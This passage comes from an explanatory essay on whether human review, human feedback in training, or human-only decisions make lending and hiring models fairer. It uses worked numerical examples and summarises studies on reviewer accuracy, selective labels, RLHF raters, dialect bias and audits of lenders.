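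The ICO's findings support this criticism, since employers had relied on managers' clicks as proof of human involvement. But the findings do not show that all oversight is ineffective. The evaluators in Lu's lending experiment reduced wrongful refusals, and Green accepts that human oversight may be useful if an agency first produces evidence that it works. The disagreement is therefore largely about who must prove whether oversight works, and at what stage.

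Supporters of oversight reply that companies can design the reviewer's job better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for an effective overseer, proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job well. Cigna's doctors could reject a proposed denial, but according to former employees they did not see the patient's file, so they lacked the knowledge to recognise a problem. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study could read every candidate's answers but had little reason to read those from red candidates.

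Faas and colleagues also held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops produced design ideas but did not show whether these approaches catch more errors.

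### How much can a reviewer catch?

Signal detection theory can help measure whether a review design works. It treats review as a search for a few errors among many sound decisions. A reviewer can err by missing an unfair rejection or by overturning a fair one.

Suppose a lender's model rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them unfairly because they should have received a loan. A reviewer reverses 60% of the unfair rejections but also mistakenly overrides 10% of the rest. The reviewer corrects 30 unfair rejections, misses 20 and makes 95 mistaken overrides.

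Only 24% of the reviewer's 125 overrides are right, even though the reviewer is much better than chance at telling fair rejections from unfair ones. Fair rejections outnumber unfair ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistakes. At six minutes a file, the work takes 100 hours, or more than three hours for each unfair rejection corrected. By the figures in the news reports, Cigna's doctors spent the same amount of time on 300,000 claims.

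The theory also separates a reviewer's skill from their willingness to override. It measures skill as:

d′ = z(share of unfair rejections spotted) − z(share of fair rejections flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. A d′ of 0 would mean the reviewer could not tell fair rejections from unfair ones.

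The reviewers in the next table are equally skilled, but need different amounts of evidence before they override.

| Reviewer | Unfair rejections corrected | Unfair rejections missed | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15 | 35 | 19 |
| Original | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Willing to override | 40 | 10 | 232 |

A company that tells its staff to override more often may therefore get more corrections without its staff judging cases any better. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken override does. An employer spends fairly little money interviewing an unsuitable candidate, but a lender that approves the wrong borrower may lose the whole loan and leave the borrower with a debt they can't afford. Reviewers need better information, more time or better training to correct more unfair rejections without making more mistaken overrides.

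### Changing what reviewers see

There is only weak evidence that recording a judgment before seeing the model's score keeps reviewers independent. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, randomly varied whether loan specialists saw the application or the model's signal first, and whether they had to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the other. Neither change made a systematic difference to their decisions. But the specialists saw the signal first in only about a tenth of cases, and weren't asked for the early estimate in about another tenth, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Entering an estimate on a screen is also less of a commitment than writing a decision that a manager will read.

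Recording officers' judgments before and after they see the score may still be useful, because it lets a lender measure how often the score changes their minds and whether it does so more often for one group than for another.

Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment mainly tested a simpler signal than a probability, which was whether the model's score was above or below a threshold. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each specialist decided 50 real applications for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time, and earned a bonus for every correct decision. The specialists had no AI for ten cases and saw the model's estimated probability of repayment for another ten. For the remaining 30, they saw only the simpler signal, with a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

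| Information from the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Full probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best with the threshold of 50, and decided about 7% faster than with the full probability. The other thresholds did not help. The bonus was the same for a correct approval and a correct refusal, so the right policy was to approve anyone with a better than even chance of repaying.

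Showing less information can help people who give the model too little weight. A specialist who distrusts the model might refuse an applicant with a predicted 55% chance of repayment. If the specialist sees only that the chance is above 50%, they can't distinguish this applicant from others at 80% or 90%, so they are more likely to approve the application.

A simpler signal improves accuracy, but it may weaken review as a safeguard. The specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, and the model alone would have been right 82% of the time, so they became more accurate by following it more closely. If the model were biased, the same signal could make them follow its bias more closely. It also hides how close a case was, so applicants with scores of 49 and 5 look the same. In the ICO's case study, for example, the manager used a red label as a reason not to read a candidate's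 answers.

Help from AI improved male specialists' accuracy nearly four times as much as female specialists', because the women relied on it less. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which specialist received the file, even if every specialist saw the same signal.

Companies can also hide information about applicants from reviewers, as Jobindex does with names and photos. Dell'Acqua cites research by Goldin and Rouse, which found that orchestras made less biased decisions when auditions concealed the musicians' gender. But hiding gender from a reviewer does not remove bias already in the score. It also keeps the reviewer from noticing that the model keeps marking down women, so somebody else at the company has to check.

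Hiding a person's traits from reviewers can remove information they need. Former Cigna doctors complained to ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial lacked basic information such as race and gender. A doctor may need to know a patient's sex to judge whether a test was appropriate, while a loan officer has no comparable reason to know an applicant's gender.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

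If reviewers can't read every case properly, a company can give them fewer. The simplest method is to send them only the cases where the model's score is close to the threshold. A more advanced method, called learning to defer, also uses records of people's decisions. It trains the system to predict whether the model or a person is more likely to be right about each case, and to send reviewers the cases where a person is.

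Suppose the lender from the signal detection example sends only 300 of its 1,000 rejections to the reviewer, and these include 40 of the 50 unfair ones. With the same skill, the reviewer corrects 24 unfair rejections and makes 26 mistaken overrides. That is six fewer corrections than before, but also 69 fewer mistakes, and the review takes 30 hours instead of 100. The lender could use the 70 hours it saved to increase the time for each file from 6 minutes to 20.

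Sending only borderline cases to a reviewer can also widen a gap between groups, because some people who are unfairly rejected have scores well below the borderline. If a model is trained on biased past decisions that treated people from certain postcodes as bad risks, it will reject them with scores too low to reach a reviewer. Suppose a model unfairly rejects 30 people in group A and 20 in group B, and the reviewer sees 28 of those in A but only 12 of those in B. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the unfair rejections they see, they will correct about 17 in A (56%) and 7 in B (36%). Reviewing every file would have corrected 60% in both groups.

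Experiments have found that letting a model decline to decide some cases can make outcomes more or less fair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) studied models that declined to answer when they were unsure. This raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) found that a system trained to defer to a human could become both more accurate and fairer, even when the human was biased. That human was simulated, so the result may not hold for a company that can't predict its reviewers' mistakes as well as the researchers could.

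A lender can reduce the risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of confident rejections from each group. If the reviewers find many errors among group B's lowest scores, the model's confidence is a poor guide to which of B's cases need review. Under deferral, the cases that no person sees are still legally solely automated decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that deferral is not an option where a human must make every final decision.

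### Testing reviewers and counting overrides

To measure a reviewer's skill, a company needs cases where it knows the right answer. Airport security services create such cases by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A lender could add fictional applications to a loan officer's queue, some rejected because of another person's debt or a misread payslip and others rejected for good reasons. It needs both kinds, since an officer who overrides every rejection would catch every planted error.

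The lender could also plant pairs of files that contain the same error but suggest applicants from different ethnic groups. If officers corrected the error more often for one group, the lender would have direct evidence of unequal review. The test would need many cases. An officer who finds 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured success rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

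Planted cases would also give reviewers the feedback they normally lack. However, they might learn to look for the kinds of error the company plants and pay less attention to others. Neither Dell'Acqua nor Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether planted cases keep reviewers attentive over months of work, so the argument for using them in lending and hiring rests mostly on analogy.

Comparing overrides between groups is simpler because a company already has most of the data. The ICO expects employers to test their recruitment systems for bias regularly and review the results every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A review of the model's scores alone would miss any disparity that people add afterwards, so the company needs to compare results before and after human review.

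In the first worked example, officers reversed 60 of 400 rejections in group A and 29 of 580 in group B. With this many decisions, a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. A company with a tenth as many applicants might see 6 reversals out of 40 in A and 3 out of 58 in B, which could easily be chance. That company would have to combine several months of decisions before drawing a conclusion, and a monthly report showing no significant gap would be little reassurance.

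A real difference in override rates does not prove that reviewers are biased. The model may have made more mistakes about group A, so officers should reverse more of its rejections for that group. To find out, the lender could take a random sample of applications the model rejected from each group and have other officers decide them without knowing the original outcome. If these officers would approve many more of group B's applicants than the first officers did, the first review failed to help some applicants it should have helped.

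## Does human input in training and refining a model make it fairer?

A reviewer's override changes one decision, but it can affect thousands of later ones if the company uses it to retrain the model. People also shape models by labelling data, rating a language model's answers, testing a model before release and giving feedback on how it treats them.

The clearest measured benefit comes from a hiring simulation, in which a model designed to try out unfamiliar kinds of candidates selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants. Training that includes human ratings has reduced open racial prejudice in language models, but has left prejudice against a dialect in place and increased a penalty for disabled candidates. Specialists at US lenders say they find less discriminatory models, although the main study of their work did not measure the effect on borrowers. Feeding overrides back into training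 and consulting the people affected are supported more by argument than by measured results.

### When overrides become training data

In the first worked example, officers reversed 15% of the model's rejections in group A but only 5% in group B, so the lender approved 66% of A and 44.9% of B. If the lender then retrains its model on those final decisions, the labels will show only who was approved, not which approvals came from officers or why, so the new model will learn the officers' pattern as if it were correct.

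The model can favour a group without knowing who belongs to it. Perhaps officers approved more people in group A because those applicants had sent extra documents. If the documents are not in the training data, the model may instead link the approvals to postcodes where many members of group A live. Everyone in those postcodes then benefits, with or without documents, so a reasonable judgment about some individuals becomes an advantage for the group.

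The table shows what happens if the lender repeats the cycle, assuming similar people apply each time, each new model exactly reproduces the last round's approval rates, and officers keep reversing the same shares of rejections.

| Stage | Approved in A | Approved in B | Selection-rate ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 18 |
| After first review | 660 | 449 | 0.68 | 21 |
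| After second review | 711 | 477 | 0.67 | 23 |
| After third review | 754 | 503 | 0.67 | 25 |

The ratio soon stops falling because approvals rise in both groups, but the gap in approval rates keeps growing. A real lender would probably raise its threshold before approvals rose this much, which would change the figures.

Overrides can also improve the training data. An officer who finds that a debt on an applicant's record belongs to someone else can correct it, which is fairer to the applicant and removes an error from the data. If officers record their reasons, the lender can train on factual corrections like this one and exclude overrides based on a general impression.

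Another option is to train on what happened after the decision. Jobindex's recommender learned from candidates' replies, but only candidates a recruiter had contacted could reply. Lenders that train on repayment have a similar problem.

### What a lender never learns about the people it refuses

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

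Testing a model only on accepted applicants can hide a large difference between groups. In the worked example, the original model approves 600 people in group A, of whom 560 repay, and 420 in group B, of whom 390 repay. The lender sees repayment rates of 93.3% and 92.9%, so the model seems to work equally well for both groups. But the lender's records don't show that the model wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy applicants in A and 35% in B. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that such testing can be especially misleading for fairness measures based on prediction errors.

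According to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), a German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. The default rate among all applicants would have been 1.7% if everyone it refused would have repaid, and 61% if they would all have defaulted. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, but the repayment records alone can't narrow the range.

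Lenders often fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. The estimates depend on assumptions that the lender usually can't check. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, found that when a lender keeps retraining with these methods, accuracy can rise while recall (the share of defaulters that the model identifies) collapses.

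Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers default, and a model identifies 120 of them but wrongly flags 80 good borrowers. Its accuracy is 84% and its recall is 60%. After several rounds of stricter selection, only 50 of 1,000 borrowers default. A model that identifies five of them and wrongly flags five others is 95% accurate, but its recall is only 10%. Accuracy is higher mainly because there are fewer defaulters to miss.

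*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) showed mathematically that simple corrections do not guarantee group fairness. The paper proposes a method that allows for uncertainty in the estimated outcomes. The method performed about as well as a system that knew every true outcome, but the tests were partly simulated.

### Approving some people in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. About 66% of these borrowers fell behind on payments for at least three months, compared with 39% of those the company accepted in the usual way.

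The model's selection can't explain all of that difference. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the dataset had defaulted, the combined default rate for accepted and rejected applicants would have been only 58%. The random sample must therefore have come from a riskier mix of applicants than the rest of the data.

The random loans still let Kozodoi and colleagues check how well lenders judge their own models. They used a measure called AUC, the chance that a model gives a safer score to a randomly chosen borrower who repays than to one who defaults. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers were typically wrong by about 0.12, which is large on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that also used data on rejected applicants reduced the error to about 0.01. They measured accuracy and profit, so the result doesn't show whether better estimates would narrow gaps between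 groups.

They also found that staff overrides complicate the corrections. When staff accept or refuse people for reasons missing from the model's data, the lender can't fully account for who ended up in its records. In simulations, the researchers' correction method worked better than an older one designed to handle such hidden reasons only when staff overrode no more than about 20% of decisions.

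A fairly small experiment would reveal the disparity to the lender in the worked example. Suppose it lends to 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, and 35 in A and 36 in B repay. It can then estimate that it wrongly rejects 16% to 24% of creditworthy applicants in A and 28% to 40% in B. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, 129 of the 200 loans would go to people who default, which costs the lender money and may leave those borrowers in serious difficulty. Smaller loans would limit the harm. Choosing only applicants just below the threshold would also be cheaper, but it would reveal little about people with very low scores. Random approval may also be unfair to individuals, because two applicants with the same file could get different answers.

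An employer can experiment more cheaply because it risks only the cost of an interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They built one conventional model that chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, based on past outcomes. A second model added a bonus for uncertainty:

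selection score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a candidate with a familiar background has an estimated chance of 12% and a bonus of 2 points, while a candidate with an unusual background has 10% and a bonus of 6. The conventional model ranks the first candidate higher, but the exploring model adds the bonus and ranks the second higher, 16 to 14. If the company interviews the second candidate, the result makes later estimates for similar people more certain, so their bonus shrinks.

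| Who selects | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The conventional model learned from past outcomes rather than copying recruiters' choices of whom to interview, yet it cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The model with exploration raised that share well above the recruiters' level, but its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the conventional model's. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration model, it still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did.

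These are estimates, because the company did not use either model to choose interviewees. The researchers knew hiring outcomes only for people recruiters had interviewed, and had to infer the rest from similar applicants. Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a biased interviewer can reject a good candidate. And a higher share is not necessarily fairer, because the selection-rate ratio also depends on how many people from each group applied.

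### How annotators and raters shape a language model

Some training data has no natural outcome such as repayment, so companies hire people to label it. An annotator might mark whether a CV shows leadership. Using several annotators removes some individual mistakes. If five people each make an independent error 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong in about 6% of cases. But if the five share the same prejudice or work under the same pressure, they may make the same errors, and the majority could still be wrong 20% of the time.

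*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this concern to people who rate a language model's answers. It argues that working conditions can change what raters notice and reward, and that shared conditions can push many of them in the same direction. The argument is plausible, but the paper proposes a way to audit ratings and does not measure how much bias working conditions cause.

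Ratings affect a language model through preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model first learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. It then produces two answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters can't read every answer, so the reward model stands in for them, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) explains.

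The reward model usually relies on a formula of this kind, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers:

chance that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If answer 1 scores one point higher, the chance rises to about 73%. The standard version assumes that all raters share the same underlying preference, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses.

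Suppose 80 of 100 raters choose a formally worded answer 90% of the time, while the other 20 choose it only 10% of the time. Overall, the raters choose it 74% of the time, so the reward model gives formal wording about one extra point. Training then pushes the language model towards formal wording for everyone. If the 20 raters come mostly from one community, the trained model barely reflects that community's preferences.

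Raters are typically crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected raters for an early GPT model who often agreed with each other. They agreed 76% of the time, while Anthropic's raters agreed 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so a lot of disagreement remained. Selecting people who agree makes the data more consistent, but it may also exclude people who notice problems that others miss.

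A more varied group of raters does not always produce different ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged how someone should act in various situations, and their preferences were similar across demographic groups. But the study was not about hiring, where people may disagree more about which candidates seem professional.

### Less open prejudice, but the same hidden prejudice

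The best-known test of human feedback appears in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer's character without mentioning race. They compared the answers with what the models said when asked directly about African Americans.

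To see what human feedback changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model favoured from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Type of stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (asked about African Americans) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (judging the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in overt stereotypes was statistically significant, but the small change in covert ones was not. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that common feedback datasets had no examples teaching models to treat the two dialects equally. GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

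The reward model may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American English texts lower and were on average 4% less accurate on them. If the reward model scores standard English higher, every later round of training can reinforce that bias, even if no rater intended it.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but later tests have found similar problems. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment, the training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, increased racial stereotyping in word-association tasks. The aligned models were less likely to represent race internally when a text was ambiguous, which may have kept their safeguards from activating. Making the models more aware of race reduced the bias. Companies therefore have reason to doubt that a model will be fair simply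 because it avoids race.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three models from 2024, all of which had this kind of training. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair giving the same meaning in both dialects, on 12 traits such as intelligence and politeness. Standard English generally got better ratings. The gap usually grew when the models saw both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3 it grew by an average of about 52%, but for some other versions of Meta's Llama model it did not grow.

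Employers often want to compare candidates, so a test that scores each application separately could underestimate the bias in a ranking. But tweets are much more informal than most job applications, and the researchers measured ratings of traits, not hiring decisions.

They also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others. The results were less consistent when the model compared tweets side by side. A fairness target chosen by researchers can therefore improve one measure and worsen another.

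### Newer models and job applications

Tests with names and stated characteristics have produced different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call back fictional candidates for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

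Gao and colleagues think alignment caused the change, but they did not test this, and one model is a weak basis for conclusions about all models from 2023. They also reject the idea that a gap favouring Black candidates is fair. Such a gap breaches individual fairness for anyone who loses an interview because of a name.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, offer better evidence about the cause. They tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations and compared ten matched pairs of models from before and after alignment. The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In the matched pairs, alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large,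 and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large.

This happened partly because alignment made the models respond to the application. Before alignment, qualifications had almost no effect on their choices, and a model that chooses nearly at random can discriminate very little. Alignment made the effects of qualifications about three and a half to four and a half times as large. The effects of gender and race grew proportionally more than that, while the disability penalty grew proportionally less.

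Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the alignment data covers. They examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples with arguments for equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Their explanation fits the results, but adding examples about disability and retraining the model would be a stronger test.

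These findings concern alignment as a whole, not only human ratings. Developers also train models on example answers and can use other language models to supply preferences. The experiments therefore can't show that hiring more or different raters would make a model fairer.

These results fit the distinction Hofmann and colleagues drew. Alignment changes how models respond when a name or statement makes someone's group fairly obvious, but it has much less effect on how they respond to subtler cues such as dialect. An employer that checks its screening tool by swapping names could find no gap and still miss a bias against the way some candidates write.

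### Specialists who test the whole model

US lenders have people whose job is to look for these disparities. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this works. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance.

The team usually starts by ranking models by risk, with those that approve or price loans near the top. It reviews the inputs for protected traits and close proxies. Some lenders keep a green list of acceptable inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need further analysis and a red list of forbidden ones. For the riskiest models, the team also compares results between groups, often using the selection-rate ratio. Most lenders do not ask borrowers for their race except on mortgages, so the team estimates it from surnames and addresses.

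If the team finds a disparity, it may look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. Teams usually remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few lenders instead build thousands of versions and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original.

Suppose the lender in the worked example tries both methods.

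| Model | AUC | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.70 |
| Original without postcode | 0.796 | 0.74 |
| Fairest of 2,000 versions | 0.793 | 0.81 |

The last model loses less than 1% of the original's AUC and raises the ratio above 0.8. In the worked example, officers would have had to reverse about 26% of all rejections to get the same improvement. But if the lender won't accept any loss of performance, it has to reject both alternatives.

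Some lenders do have a rule like that. Executives decide whether a fairer model is worth the cost, and they can overrule the fair lending team. One outside specialist called the argument over acceptable losses "the source of half of my misery in life". Some interviewees pointed out that lenders tolerate larger losses elsewhere, for example by letting a model's performance drop by several percent before retraining it.

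Legal caution also limits the search. Lenders may not treat applicants differently because of race, and many take this to mean that the people who build a model should not see data on race. Some developers can't see the results of the fairness tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Many lenders also avoid newer techniques that use data on race during training, although most interviewees thought the older method of removing one input at a time no longer worked for complex models.

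The choice of test can hide a disparity. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if the gap has not grown. This check would miss historical bias, because the past rates already reflect it. Tests usually cover race and sex but not other protected traits such as disability. One lawyer's institution often does no statistical testing on models that use ordinary credit data.

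These teams oversee a system rather than individual cases, and replacing a model can change the result for every later applicant. Their work can therefore improve group fairness without doing much for individual fairness. It would not count as meaningful human involvement in a particular refusal under Article 22.

The interviews are good evidence of what lenders do, but weaker evidence that the searches reduce disparities, because Black and colleagues did not measure disparities before and after them. The sample also did not include smaller lenders. Interviewees said that regular inspections by regulators motivated the work more than lawsuits did. Regulation B has since dropped its disparate-impact test, which may weaken the pressure from regulators, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering disparate impact.

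### Feedback from the people affected

Applicants could also help decide what a fair model should do. Before their study of Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers interviewed job seekers, recruiters and company representatives about fairness in hiring, and used the answers to choose how to measure it. They used the interviews only for that purpose, so the study can't show whether this kind of feedback makes recommendations fairer.

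Such feedback could make a large difference, because people may disagree about what fairness requires. In the worked example, the original model approves 600 people in A and 420 in B. A panel that wanted equal approval rates would ask for 180 more approvals in B, while one that wanted equal wrongful rejection rates would need only 90, if the lender could identify the right applicants. More data can't settle which panel is right, because the panels apply different standards.

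A panel's makeup matters for the same reason it matters among raters. If the lender averages everyone's answers and only a few panel members come from group B, their views will have little effect. A panel without disabled members might also overlook the penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

A lender could measure the benefit by training two versions of its model, one with the panel's feedback and one without. It would then compare how often each version wrongly rejects applicants in each group, using loans it had approved at random.

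## Are decisions made by people without AI fairer?

A non-AI alternative improves fairness only if the people who run it decide more fairly than the model does. In lending, there is little reason to assume they do. When some US banks automated how they processed pandemic loans, a larger share of their loans went to Black-owned businesses. Minority mortgage applicants face similar unexplained approval gaps at highly automated lenders and at traditional ones. The evidence on hiring is more mixed, and recruiters have sometimes chosen a more balanced group than a model would have.

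### What matched applications show

Researchers can measure how differently employers treat two groups by sending employers fictional applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually a name. In the best-known résumé audit, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a selection-rate ratio of roughly 0.67. They assigned the names at random, so qualifications can't explain the gap.

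In a larger audit from 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so the average is a poor guide to any one employer. Large employers may also screen applications with software, so this newer gap may not come from human judgment alone.

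*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) cites audits in which loan officers treated fictional Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants worse than otherwise identical White applicants. Such audits are strong evidence of unequal treatment, but they usually can't show whether an officer dislikes a group or assumes that its members are riskier. US law forbids unequal treatment for either reason.

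### The outcome test

An outcome test looks for bias in real lending decisions by comparing the profit from each group's marginal applicants, the people a lender only just approves. If loan officers apply the same standard to everyone, marginal applicants from each group should be equally profitable. If those from one group are more profitable, officers held that group to a stricter standard, rejecting members who would have earned the lender as much as people they approved from other groups.

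Comparing average repayment rates among all approved borrowers would give the wrong answer. Suppose officers approve anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In group A, 80 of 100 approved borrowers have a 95% chance and 20 have an 80% chance. In group B, 20 have a 95% chance and 80 have an 80% chance. On average, 92% of A's borrowers and 83% of B's will repay, which looks like leniency towards B, although officers applied the same standard to both.

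Researchers can study marginal applicants, those whom only the more lenient officers would approve, if a lender assigns cases to officers at random and some officers are stricter than others. For example, suppose a strict officer approves 60 of 100 native-born applicants, and a lenient one approves 70 of a similar 100. If the lenient officer's loans earn £1,000 more in total, the lender earns about £100 from each of the ten extra borrowers. If the same calculation gives £600 per extra immigrant borrower, officers held immigrants to a higher standard. The method assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves.

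Dobbie and colleagues used this approach at a British lender that made expensive short-term loans. Among marginal applicants, immigrants earned the lender £570 more in long-term profit than native-born applicants, and older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. They found no such difference between men and women. The lender had matched applicants with examiners of the same nationality, so sharing an applicant's background did not prevent the bias.

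The examiners' incentives explain this result better than prejudice does. The lender judged its examiners on short-term defaults, and the gaps disappeared when the researchers used that measure instead of long-term profit. Immigrants and older people were more likely to miss early payments even when they were just as profitable in the long run.

Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model trained to predict long-term profit would have eliminated the bias and earned about 61% more per marginal applicant. But the examiners' decisions closely resembled a statistical rule for minimising short-term defaults. A model trained to predict those defaults would probably have treated immigrants much as the examiners did, so some of the improvement came from choosing a better goal. The test also defines unfairness by what the lender earns, though a refused applicant may have been better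 off without such an expensive loan.

### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied loans that private lenders made to US businesses under the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 and 2021. Credit risk could not justify unequal treatment because the government fully guaranteed the loans. A fixed formula based on payroll set the size of each loan. Lenders received far more applications than they could process and largely chose for themselves whom to serve first.

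The researchers estimated owners' race from their names and locations, which is roughly the information a loan officer sees. They examined group fairness in who received loans, and then whether similar firms had the same chance of receiving one.

| Type of lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned firms |
|---|---|
| Small banks | 3.3% |
| Four largest banks | 6.2% |
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% |

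Fintech lenders, which operate mainly online, had the most automated systems, and small banks had the least automated. Much of the difference in lending to Black-owned firms arose because automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and did not depend on having a branch nearby. Both factors helped Black-owned firms without any change in how individual employees treated them.

Two more comparisons suggest that bias also played a part. Some smaller banks outsourced their processing to a software company during the programme. Their share of loans to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, compared with similar banks that didn't outsource. After the researchers accounted for loan size, location and other characteristics, the increase was still 4.3 points. The increase was larger in places with more racial hostility, which the researchers measured partly by how often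 people made racist Google searches.

The other comparison used about 280,000 completed applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a bank or a fintech lender almost at random. Fintech lenders were equally likely to lend to Black-owned firms and to others. Banks were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms, a relative difference of 12.3%. The selection-rate ratio was therefore about 0.88, which would not trigger the four-fifths warning, even though the lenders had no financial risk that could justify the gap.

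This study is the strongest evidence that removing people from part of a lending process can reduce racial disparities. However, the software mostly handled applications and checked payroll records, and didn't need to predict who would repay, so the study isn't evidence that a credit-scoring model is fairer than a loan officer. A lender could automate the same checks without AI. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which sells document-processing services to lenders and supplied some of the data, but the main comparison between banks did not depend on its bank-statement records.

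### Mortgages with and without discretion

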